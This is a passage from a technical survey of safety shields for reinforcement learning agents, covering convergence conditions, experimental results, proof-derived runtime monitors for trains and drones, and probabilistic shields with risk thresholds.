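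The argument requires $\sigma$ to stay the same over time. Suppose engineers measure the tank's inflow more accurately halfway through training and allow the agent to open the valve at 94 litres. Proposing "open" at 94 litres used to keep the valve closed and now opens it, so the agent's estimate mixes the two effects. After a single change the agent can still adapt if it keeps exploring, but if the rule keeps changing, the agent has no fixed MDP on which to converge. Könighofer and colleagues state the same condition but also describe shields that relax their limits as the agent becomes more proficient. Convergence theory does not cover such a shield while it is still changing.

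The convergence argument also requires the learner to observe the shield's state. The water level and the valve's position do not show how long the valve has kept its setting, so the shield may override "open" at one moment and allow it at another for a reason the learner cannot observe. This violates the Markov assumption but does not affect safety. The requirement conflicts with one attraction of post-shielding, that the agent need not know about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the learner can still ignore the shield if the rule concerns only the current label and that label also determines the abstraction's state, because the shield then needs no memory.

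Adding a shield, even a fixed and visible one, does not make a learning algorithm converge if it has no convergence guarantee of its own. Methods based on neural networks generally have no such guarantee on ordinary MDPs, so experiments are needed to find out how they behave with a shield.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks in four domains. In two of them the agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table of estimates in Q-learning. For the water tank they also tried SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates its estimates using the next action the agent actually takes.

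| Task | Learning method | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs | Q-learning | 2 seconds | No violations, faster learning |
| 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning | 0.6 seconds | No violations, best route found in only one version |
| Car driving around a block | Deep Q-network | 2 seconds | No crashes, faster learning |
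| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Deep Q-network | Not reported | No violations, same score |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | Under 1 second | Same final policy, reached sooner |

In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or, in the larger grid, an opponent. In the smaller grid, it was also not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward there, while a robot with a post-shield and a ranking of three actions did.

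On the larger grid, the design of the shield affected the final policy. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route. The others, which proposed a single action or received penalties, settled on a worse one.

The car's unshielded agent improved but was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out and could not surface without divers while it had enough oxygen. The agent received only screen images, while the shield took its inputs from the game's internal state. The result shows that a shield can control an agent that learns from images, but not whether a shield could read the oxygen level from those images.

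The paper presents the results as learning curves and does not state how many training runs each curve represents. Reinforcement learning can vary a lot from one run to another, so the missing number makes the claim about speed harder to assess. It matters little for the absence of violations, which the correctness theorem already predicts.

### A drone with an adversary

In November 2025, Könighofer and colleagues published a demonstration in *Communications of the ACM* that averages its results over five runs. The delivery drone now has to avoid a second drone as well as the buildings, and the shield's model treats the second drone as an adversary that tries to cause a collision. The agent is rewarded for reaching the target and penalised for each violation, with a small penalty for each step.

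The researchers used a masked version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly using experience gathered with the current or a very recent policy. They trained agents with and without a pre-shield for about 120,000 steps. The shielded agent never violated the rule and converged much faster. The unshielded agent eventually learnt to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it accumulated violations while learning. The article shows the number of violations only as a curve, on an axis that runs to 1,500.

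The paper attributes the faster learning to the shield handling the difficult part of the task, which is avoiding the second drone. The agent then only has to learn an efficient delivery route. Some of the speedup therefore comes from the model that the engineers supplied, since an unshielded agent has to learn the same information through collisions. The comparison is fair for an engineer who already has the model, but it does not count the effort of building one.

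### Masking, replacement and projection

Results from tasks with a more physical flavour are less uniform. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of restricting actions. Masking is what a pre-shield does. Replacement and projection are forms of post-shielding. Replacement substitutes a safe action that may have nothing to do with the proposal, such as a random one or a fixed emergency action. Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal:

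$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to } \hat a \text{ being safe in state } s$$

This suits continuous actions such as a rotor's thrust, where one can reduce a dangerous command by just enough to make it safe.

The researchers used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and all three methods used the same set of safe states. As the theory predicts, none of the protected agents violated the safety rule, but the unprotected agents still violated it after learning had converged.

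On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. Projection moves unsafe proposals to the edge of the safe set, from where few safe actions may remain at the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost none. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection optimisation without a solution. The masking result is weaker evidence about pre-shields in general, because the continuous version could handle only box-shaped sets of safe actions centred in the full range, though masking performed well with discrete actions.

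The same experiments compared four ways of handling the credit problem. The agent learned from its proposed action, from the executed action, from the proposed action with a penalty if it was unsafe, or from both the executed action and the penalised proposal. The table gives the results for PPO with continuous actions and random replacement, measured over 30 quadrotor flights after training. A reward closer to zero is better.

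| What the agent learnt from | Mean reward | Share of steps the shield corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action and its reward | −0.43 | 86% |
| Executed action, plus the penalised proposal | −0.36 | 41% |
| Proposed action and the resulting reward | −0.39 | 23% |
| Proposed action and the reward minus a penalty | −0.28 | 10% |

Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the shield executed, but this gave the worst result in this test. PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, whereas here the shield chose many of the actions at random. The agent also received no signal that its own proposals were unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend learning from the executed action only with off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. Learning from the proposed action fits the convergence argument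 better, because that argument treats the shield as part of the environment.

Averaged over all five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, but it didn't improve reward in every case. When the shield substituted a fixed emergency action rather than a random one, PPO earned about the same reward without a penalty (−0.27) as with one (−0.31), though the shield corrected 27% of its steps without the penalty and 8% with it.

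### Faster learning and dependence on the shield

There is fairly good evidence that shields can speed up learning in small, discrete tasks with an accurate model. They help partly because the agent has fewer actions to try and spends its time in safe states instead of restarting after a crash. In the grid worlds, the agent also updated at least two estimates whenever the shield corrected it, so part of the gain came from extra updates per step. On the quadrotor and the pendulum, Krasowski and colleagues found that protected agents did better early in training and converged about as fast as unprotected ones, or faster.

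A shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visits to unsafe states may help an agent understand its task and generalise, and that a restrictive shield may keep the agent from finding the best policy. In their second demonstration, with a drone in the wind, a shield that allowed no risk led to a longer route and a lower final reward. A post-shield can slow exploration further if it keeps replacing different proposed actions with the same safe one.

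A high reward during training can also hide how little the agent has learnt about safety. In the quadrotor test, the agent that the shield corrected on 86% of its steps flew as safely as the one it corrected on 10%, because the shield made both safe. The difference would appear if the shield failed or an engineer switched it off, so the share of corrected steps is worth reporting alongside the reward. Even 10% would be far too high for an agent that had to fly without a shield.

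### Choosing the replacement by its later reward

A post-shield that always substitutes the same action can keep an agent safe but prevent it from ever finishing its task. Suppose a new obstacle blocks the route a robot has learnt. The robot proposes to move forward, the shield replaces this with "stop", and the robot stays where it is. Because its policy is fixed, it proposes the same action at every step that follows.

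Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, choose the replacement by simulating what would follow. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns from steps simulated with a model of the environment. At each step, the predictive shield works as follows:

1. It checks whether the agent's policy stays safe up to a horizon $N$, where $N=0$ covers only the next action. If so, the agent follows its policy.
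2. If not, the program makes a temporary copy of the Q-estimates for all states within reach.
3. It simulates many steps from those states. Whenever a simulated action is unsafe, a fallback action replaces it, and the program credits the outcome to the original proposal in the temporary copy.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate in the copy, or occasionally a random one. The shield checks this action too and applies the fallback if it is unsafe.

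At the next step the program starts again from the original estimates. The final check ensures that the system never breaks the rule if it starts in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. The paper assumes that such a controller is available. Errors in the simulation can slow the robot but can't make it unsafe, provided the separate model used for the safety check is correct.

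With $N \ge 1$, the method can intervene several steps before an unsafe action, so its interference is not minimal, but it can find a good way around the danger. With a complete model, a static environment, suitable learning parameters and a horizon long enough to cover every reachable state, the temporary estimates converge to those of the best safe policy.

Jin and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds that changed after training. In one, new obstacles blocked the learnt route. The unshielded agent hit them, and the agent with a "stop" shield got stuck. The agent with the predictive shield also got stuck with $N=0$, but with $N=1$ it reached the goal in about 6% more steps than the shortest safe route, averaged over several starting cells. Raising $N$ to 2 reduced the excess to about 5% and increased the computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step. Part of the remaining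 excess comes from the random actions the method uses to escape loops.

In the other grid, a gate on the learnt route stayed closed until the third step. The simple "stop" shield did best because waiting at the gate happened to be optimal. The predictive shield with $N=1$ took about 6% longer. An agent retrained with the closed gate learnt to go around it and needed 35% more steps than the optimum. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been the right choice, but the "stop" shield would have kept the agent waiting.

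Neither test included obstacles that move freely, and the optimality argument does not cover them. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells three steps later, more than half of either grid. A shield with a hard guarantee would have to keep the agent out of all of them, which could leave no route to the goal.

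## Monitoring conditions derived from a proof

The shields described so far come from a backward calculation over a finite list of game states. A train's position and speed vary continuously, so no program can list all its states. Engineers could round them to a grid, as the water-tank abstraction rounds the level to whole litres, but dividing 10 kilometres of track into one-metre steps and speeds up to 50 metres a second into steps of 0.1 already gives 5 million states. A train with weaker brakes also needs a new calculation. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* that such rounding often greatly reduces precision and safety. Engineers can instead prove by algebra that a controller is safe at every position and speed, then take from the proof the formulas that a shield must check at run time.

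### Programs that include physics

A hybrid program describes a controller and the physical system around it in one notation, mixing ordinary commands with differential equations. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a water tank as their example. Its level is $x$ litres and its capacity is $m$. The controller sets the net inflow $f$, in litres per second, at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds:

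$$\Big(f := *;\;\; ?\big(-1 \le f \le \tfrac{m-x}{\varepsilon}\big);\;\; t := 0;\;\; \{x' = f,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; x \ge 0 \wedge t \le \varepsilon\}\Big)^*$$

- $f := *$ gives $f$ an arbitrary value.
- The question mark is a test, which discards every run in which the condition fails.
- Inside the curly brackets, the level changes at rate $f$ while the clock $t$ runs. This can stop at any moment, and must stop after $\varepsilon$ seconds at the latest.
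- The star repeats the whole cycle any number of times.

The test keeps the tank from filling up before the next decision. If the controller acts every second and a 100-litre tank holds 99.5 litres, the net inflow can be at most 0.5 litres a second.

Differential dynamic logic makes statements about such programs. For a program $\alpha$ and a condition $\varphi$, the formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every run of $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ means that it holds after at least one. A safety claim has the form

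$$\mathit{init} \to [(\mathit{ctrl};\mathit{plant})^*]\,\mathit{safe},$$

where $\mathit{ctrl}$ is the controller and $\mathit{plant}$ the physics. If the system starts in a state that satisfies $\mathit{init}$, it stays safe however many cycles follow. Because the physics can stop at any moment, the claim also covers the time between decisions. The controller in the claim usually allows several actions, and a learning agent can find out which of them works best.

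### When a train may accelerate

Feng and colleagues explain the method with a train at position $x$ that must stop by a point $e$ further along the track. In each cycle the train either brakes with deceleration $B$ or accelerates at rate $A$. It may have to wait up to $T$ seconds, its reaction time, before it can switch between the two.

A train that brakes from speed $v$ takes $v/B$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, and so travels $v^2/2B$. If it first accelerates for $T$ seconds, it covers $vT + AT^2/2$ and reaches the speed $v + AT$, from which it still has to brake. Accelerating is therefore safe if

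$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres a second, with $A = 1$ and $B = 2$ metres per second squared and a reaction time of $T = 1$ second. If it accelerates for that second, it travels 20.5 metres and reaches 21 metres a second, from which it needs $21^2/4 = 110.25$ metres to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if at least 130.75 metres remain. If the reaction time were 2 seconds, at least 163 metres would have to remain.

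### The loop invariant

To prove the claim for any number of cycles, one needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and still holds after every cycle. For the train it is

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le e,$$

which means that the train can still stop in time if it brakes now. This is the initial condition of the model, and it implies $x \le e$ because the braking distance is never negative. While the train brakes, the distance it covers and the reduction in its braking distance cancel exactly, so the left-hand side stays constant. If the train accelerates, the test guarantees that the invariant holds after $T$ seconds. It also holds at every earlier moment, when the train has covered less ground and is moving more slowly.

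The invariant takes the place of the winning region, because from every state that satisfies it, some action keeps the system inside. If an invariant doesn't describe the largest such set, the shield is still correct but stricter than necessary. The train's invariant does describe the largest set, since a train that violates it overruns even under full braking. A person usually has to find the invariant, and a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X checks the proof. But one proof covers all positive values of $A$, $B$ and $T$, so a train with weaker brakes needs only a different number in the formula.

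### The controller monitor and the model monitor

The proof applies to a real train only if its controller stays within the choices in the model and the train moves as the equations describe. Mitsch and Platzer check both at run time. Their method, ModelPlex, starts from the question of whether the model could have produced the observed change. Writing $x^+$ and $v^+$ for the new position and speed, the formula

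$$\langle \mathit{ctrl};\mathit{plant}\rangle\,(x = x^+ \wedge v = v^+)$$

means that some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. An on-board computer cannot evaluate this directly, because it contains a differential equation. Mitsch and Platzer transform it by proof steps into ordinary arithmetic, so the resulting condition comes with its own proof of correctness.

The controller monitor checks the proposed action before the train carries it out. For the train, it accepts $a = -B$ always and $a = A$ whenever the distance condition holds. The model monitor compares the states before and after the action. If $t$ seconds have passed, it requires an acceptable action $a$ and

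$$0 \le t \le T, \qquad v^+ = v + at \ge 0, \qquad x^+ = x + vt + \frac{at^2}{2}.$$

After one second of acceleration from 20 metres a second, the speed must be exactly 21 metres a second. No real sensor is that precise, so a usable model has to allow a range of accelerations, and the distance condition must hold for the worst value in that range.

If the observed change does not fit the model, Mitsch and Platzer's monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as braking, but this may come too late. Suppose the train accelerates with 130.75 metres left, and an unexpected slope increases its speed by 1.3 metres per second instead of 1. One second later, 110.1 metres remain, but the train needs 113.4 to stop, even if the brakes work as modelled. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety after a deviation only if its size has a known limit that the safety margin takes into account. Without such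 a limit, the fail-safe action is only a best effort.

The monitors also have to run correctly as software. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs from the model to the executable controller and tested the result on commodity robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the model fits the physical environment, which the monitors check at run time.

### Justified speculative control

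Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, put a learning agent behind the two monitors. In their method, justified speculative control, each step runs as follows:

1. The model monitor checks whether the last change of state fits the model.
2. If it fits, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If it does not fit, the agent may choose any action.
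4. The agent updates its estimates from the result.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the agent reaches during learning is safe, whatever learning algorithm it uses. Accuracy here means that every action the controller monitor accepts leads to a state the model allows. The guarantee extends to the finished policy if the designer supplies a fallback policy known to be safe.

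Once reality departs from the model, the agent has no guarantee. The argument for then letting it act outside the list of safe actions is that the proof no longer supports the list, and the right response may not be on it. ModelPlex does the opposite and switches to a fail-safe action. That looks better for a train near the end of its track, since braking is probably still better than a random choice. The guarantee does not automatically return when the model fits again. In the slope example, the track may level out and every later change may match the equations, but the controller monitor still accepts braking and the train still overruns by about 3 metres.

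Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it or losing it. They trained agents with Q-learning and ran each finished policy from 12,848 starting states. In half the tests, a random disturbance shifted the gap between the cars by 2 units with 5% probability. The table gives the number of starting states that led to each outcome after 100,000 training steps.

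| Environment | Agent | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Plain Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With disturbances | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbances | Plain Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented all crashes in the accurate model and nearly all with disturbances. By Fulton and Platzer's figures, the monitored agent fell behind more than five times as often as the plain agent, although they write that it fell behind less often. The monitored agent followed the lead car steadily from under 4% of the starting states. The plain agent still crashed from 82% of them, so it had hardly learnt the task, and the comparison gives little evidence about learning speed.

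In a variant of the method, an agent outside the model earns reward for returning to behaviour that fits the model. With disturbances at 50% of steps, this reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34, and at 5% from 3 to 2. These differences are small, and the paper does not mention repeated runs. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the controller monitor to filter actions but omits the model monitor, so no monitor would warn its agent if the proof stopped applying.

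### Bounds that tighten during operation

A shield designed for the worst-case performance of a train's brakes may restrict the train more than necessary. Feng and colleagues make the shield less restrictive as measurements come in. This doesn't require a new proof because their distance condition includes bounds on unknown quantities as symbols, and the original proof holds for any correct values of these bounds.

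In one example, a train's acceleration under a command $u$ is $\theta u + \varphi$, with $\theta$ and $\varphi$ unknown. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline{\theta}$ and $\varphi$ is at most $\bar{\varphi}$, full braking ($u = -B$) gives a deceleration of at least $\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$. With $B = 2$, bounds of 0.7 and 0.2 guarantee a deceleration of 1.2 metres per second squared, so a train travelling at 20 metres per second needs up to 167 metres to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.1, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 1.8 and the distance falls to 111 metres. The proof must also show that tightening a bound never reclassifies a safe state as unsafe.

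The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. To compute an upper bound on a fixed quantity, the program averages $n$ independent measurements and adds a margin of $\sigma z_\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $z_\varepsilon$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the margin is 1.12 for one measurement and 0.11 for a hundred. Each new bound uses up part of a total safety budget. When none is left, the bounds stay as they are and the agent can continue under them.

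This calculation would be invalid if the agent took ten measurements and kept only the most favourable. The part of the agent that decides which measurements to combine therefore never receives their values, and it can use each measurement in only one control cycle. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, a whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget. The theorem assumes that the equations are correct apart from the unknown quantities, that the noise has the stated distribution, and that the run starts in a state satisfying the invariant with correct bounds.

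Unknowns can also vary along the track, as a slope does. If the designer knows how much the slope's effect can change per metre, a measurement at one point bounds the effect nearby, but the bound loosens with distance. For example, if the effect changes by at most 0.002 metres per second squared per metre, the bound from a measurement 50 metres back loosens by 0.1 metres per second squared.

Feng and colleagues tested adaptive shields in four simulated tasks, one of which had two kinds of track. In the river task, a robot with a lamp has to find a bridge at night. In the aircraft task, a plane meets an intruder that may or may not follow the standard rules for avoiding collisions. The fixed shield in the table uses the same proof as the adaptive shields but never tightens its bounds.

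| Task | Return: no shield | Return: adaptive shield | Return: fixed shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varied, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

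The figures are means over three runs. No shielded agent crashed in training or testing, and the adaptive shield recovered much of the reward that the fixed one lost. In the river task, the robot with the adaptive shield learnt to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and walk along the water until it found the bridge, whereas the robot with the fixed shield could not learn the task.

The simulators matched the models, so the theorem predicts the observed absence of crashes. Three runs are too few to confirm a budget as small as the $10^{-7}$ per episode used in most tasks. These budgets also add up across episodes. If every episode in the aircraft task lasted its full 40 steps, the 400,000 training steps made 10,000 episodes, with a combined bound of 0.1%.

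Running the shield took at most 15% of the training time. The main burden is the expert's work. The four tasks produced 32 statements to prove, and KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them automatically or with trivial help. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### Rules about numbers as a finite game

Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, automate more of the work by converting rules about numbers into a finite game. LTL modulo theories is LTL with comparisons such as $y > 9$ in place of simple true-or-false facts. In their example, the environment chooses an integer $x$ at each step and the agent answers with an integer $y$:

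$$\mathsf{G}\big((x < 10) \to \mathsf{X}\,(y > 9)\big) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\big((x \ge 10) \to (y \le x)\big)$$

Suppose $x$ is 5 and then 10. At the later step, $y$ must be greater than 9 and at most 10. If the agent proposes 11, the shield replaces it with 10, the only legal value.

To compute the shield, a program replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that records which combinations of truth values arithmetic allows. For example, if $x$ is below 10, then $y$ cannot both exceed 9 and be at most $x$. Grouping the infinitely many values of $x$ by the combinations they leave open to the agent gives only a few classes, so an ordinary LTL tool can solve the game. At run time, a solver converts the true-or-false answer back into a number and can choose the safe number closest to the agent's proposal.

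Rodríguez and colleagues prove two versions correct. One follows a single winning strategy and is quicker to compute, but it may override safe proposals that differ from the strategy. The other uses the winning region and intervenes less.

Each comparison uses values from a single step, so the logic cannot directly express how a train's next position depends on its current position and speed. An engineer could use the braking condition as a rule, but would first have to derive it from the physics, as in the proof above.

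The method took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce a final numerical output on 13 specifications from earlier work on shields for real-valued signals, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the earlier method. Choosing the output closest to the agent's proposal raised the average to about 0.171 milliseconds. The earlier method handles only linear arithmetic over real numbers, while the new one also handles integers and any other theory in which a solver can decide the necessary formulas.

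## Shields that permit a limited risk

Shields based on a winning region or a loop invariant block every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. In some environments this leaves the agent with no action at all. Sensors and actuators, for example, rarely fail, but a failure can be catastrophic. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a model is too optimistic if it leaves out such failures, and too pessimistic to be useful if it assumes the sensors always fail. A shield that treats the wind as an adversary has to block any route that passes close to a building.

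A probabilistic shield uses a model that gives the probability of each gust or failure, and allows an action if the risk is low enough. Engineers rarely know these probabilities exactly, but most of the methods below assume they are known.

### Risk within a fixed number of steps

Probabilistic shields usually assess risk over only a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain over unlimited time. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

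Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from state $s$, and $r_h(s,a)$ the lowest such probability if the agent first takes action $a$. Then

$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s'), \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a r_h(s,a),$$

with $x_h(s) = 1$ in every unsafe state and $x_0(s) = 0$ in every other state. A program starts from $x_0$ and works up to the chosen horizon, in time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The shield then allows action $a$ in state $s$ if $r_h(s,a) \le \varepsilon$.

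Suppose when the delivery drone flies north from cell 4A, the wind carries it into the building with probability 0.05, and the lowest risk from 4B over the remaining steps is 0.02. Flying north then has a risk of $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.069$. A shield with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows this move, but one with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ does not.

An agent that takes only permitted actions can still by chance reach a state where every action exceeds the risk threshold. A shield that permits limited risk therefore needs a fallback in normal operation, whereas a shield with an absolute guarantee needs one only if its model is wrong or it starts in a state from which safety cannot be guaranteed. The shield in Pranger and Könighofer (2026), *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, falls back to the action with the lowest risk.

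### How permitted risks add up

$r_h(s,a)$ is the risk if the agent behaves as safely as possible after taking the action, but nothing forces it to. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a four-step task. At each step, the agent can take a harmless action or a risky one that causes harm with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so an agent that doesn't randomise its choices may take the risky action at most once.

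A shield with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows the risky action at the first step because the agent could take harmless actions from then on. It allows the action at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps comes to harm with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.344$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, risk does not accumulate because every allowed action carries no risk.

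| Rule | Risky actions allowed in four steps | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treat each step separately | Four | 34.4% |
| Count the risk already taken | One | 10% |
| Ban the risky action | None | 0% |

The ban works in this example because a harmless action is always available. In many environments every action carries some risk, so a ban would leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. Könighofer and colleagues also decide against counting past risk. Shields that count it tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of dangers it has already survived. The researchers instead treat each step separately and accept that the total risk can exceed $\varepsilon$.

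The purpose of the limit determines whether it should include risks that have already passed without harm. If a regulator allows one crash in a hundred flights, the limit applies to whole flights, so a risk taken in the first minute counts even when nothing happens. But a pilot deciding what to do next can ignore that risk once it has passed.

### Demonstrations with a fixed threshold

Könighofer and colleagues tested shields of this kind on a drone that must deliver a parcel without hitting a building. The wind has its own direction in each grid cell and displaces the drone with 5% probability. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

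Without a shield, the drone learnt the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings where a collision was fairly likely. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew through the gap but kept slightly further from the buildings. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it had to go round, which lowered its final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training. The agents allowed some risk learnt faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent or the agent allowed no risk. Their shields had removed the most dangerous routes from the search and left most of the others. These results come from only one map, though. The article also plots accumulated violations rather than the share of flights that ended in a crash, so readers cannot compare the total risk with $\varepsilon$.

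Few reinforcement learning researchers know how to write the model a shield needs. Pranger and Könighofer address this with MiniGridSafe, a library that adds slippery tiles and hostile agents to a popular collection of grid worlds and generates the shield's model automatically. They published results for two environments in June 2026, averaged over five runs per setting.

In the first environment, a robot crosses slippery tiles beside lava and slips north or south with probability 0.1. The safety rule has no time limit, and the two shields used risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With either shield, the robot earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded robot reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In the second environment, an adversary tries to catch the robot, and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded robot soon learnt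 to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learnt to avoid capture and its reward stayed low.

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the specified threshold. This guarantee holds for each action, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards, but not for a whole run. The shield's model and the environment come from the same description, so the model matches the environment exactly, which no engineer can expect with a real robot. The software stores every state individually, so it can handle only small state spaces.

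### A threshold relative to the safest action

A fixed threshold is awkward when the level of danger varies, because in some states even the safest action exceeds it. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta \cdot r_h(s,a) \le x_h(s),$$

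where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1$ the agent may take only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. With $\delta = 0.5$ the agent may take up to twice the lowest possible risk. If that is 2%, the limit is 4%, and if it is 30%, the limit is 60%. The shield thus accepts larger risks in more dangerous states. If a risk-free action exists, however, the shield blocks every action with any risk at all, unless $\delta$ is 0.

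The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has an allowed action, and the lowest achievable risk is the same with the shield as without it. Jansen and colleagues prove both results, but neither limits the total risk of an agent that repeatedly chooses riskier actions. They acknowledge that a series of bad choices may violate the rule with high probability.

They also consider a stricter rule, which assumes the worst possible behaviour after each action. This rule would actually bound the total risk but could block every action. In the four-step task with a 10% limit, it would reject even the harmless action at the first step, because three risky actions could follow, with a total risk of 27.1%.

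Jansen and colleagues tested the relative threshold on the video game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes. They left the dots out of the shield's model because dots do not affect safety, which reduced one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. For each position separately, the program calculated the risk from each ghost over the next ten steps, then combined the results. Treating the ghosts separately saves a great deal of computing, but it can understate the danger because the best escape from one ghost may lead to another. If the agent stopped making progress, the program lowered $\delta$ until the agent improved.

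The table gives averages over 300 training games with a simple form of Q-learning.

| Maze size and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 by 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 by 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 by 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

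The shield raised the score in every maze but hardly helped the agent win against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield with a ten-step horizon cannot keep the agent from being surrounded. The shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours to compute on one processor core.

In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other vehicles. It completed 16% of its runs without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at the nearest eight. Shielding more crossings made little further difference.

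### Why a shield cannot keep the limit and spare every safe agent

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, May 2026) examines what a shield can guarantee about the risk of a whole run. Ideally, a shield would keep every agent's total risk at or below a limit $\nu$ and never interfere with an agent that already respects the limit. If $\nu = 0$, the classical shield does both. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can do both.

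A drone with a crash limit of 50% illustrates their counterexample. The wind carries the drone into an east or a west courtyard with equal probability. Each courtyard has a safe exit and a bad exit that always ends in a crash. A drone that takes the bad exit in only one of the courtyards crashes on half its flights, which the limit allows, but a drone that takes it in both always crashes. During a flight the shield observes only one courtyard, so it has no information about what the drone would have done in the other. To stop the drone that always crashes, the shield must block the bad exit in at least one courtyard, which also interferes with a drone that takes the bad exit only there and so stays within the limit.

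A shield therefore has to make some assumption about the branches a run did not take. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk taken:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(r(s_k, d_k) - x(s_k)\big)$$

Here $h_k$ is the run up to step $k$, $\Pr(h_k)$ is its probability, and $d_k$ is the agent's choice, which may be a random mixture of actions. The risks $r$ and $x$ are defined as before but without a time limit. The shield accepts the agent's choices as long as $R_t \le \nu - x(s_0)$.

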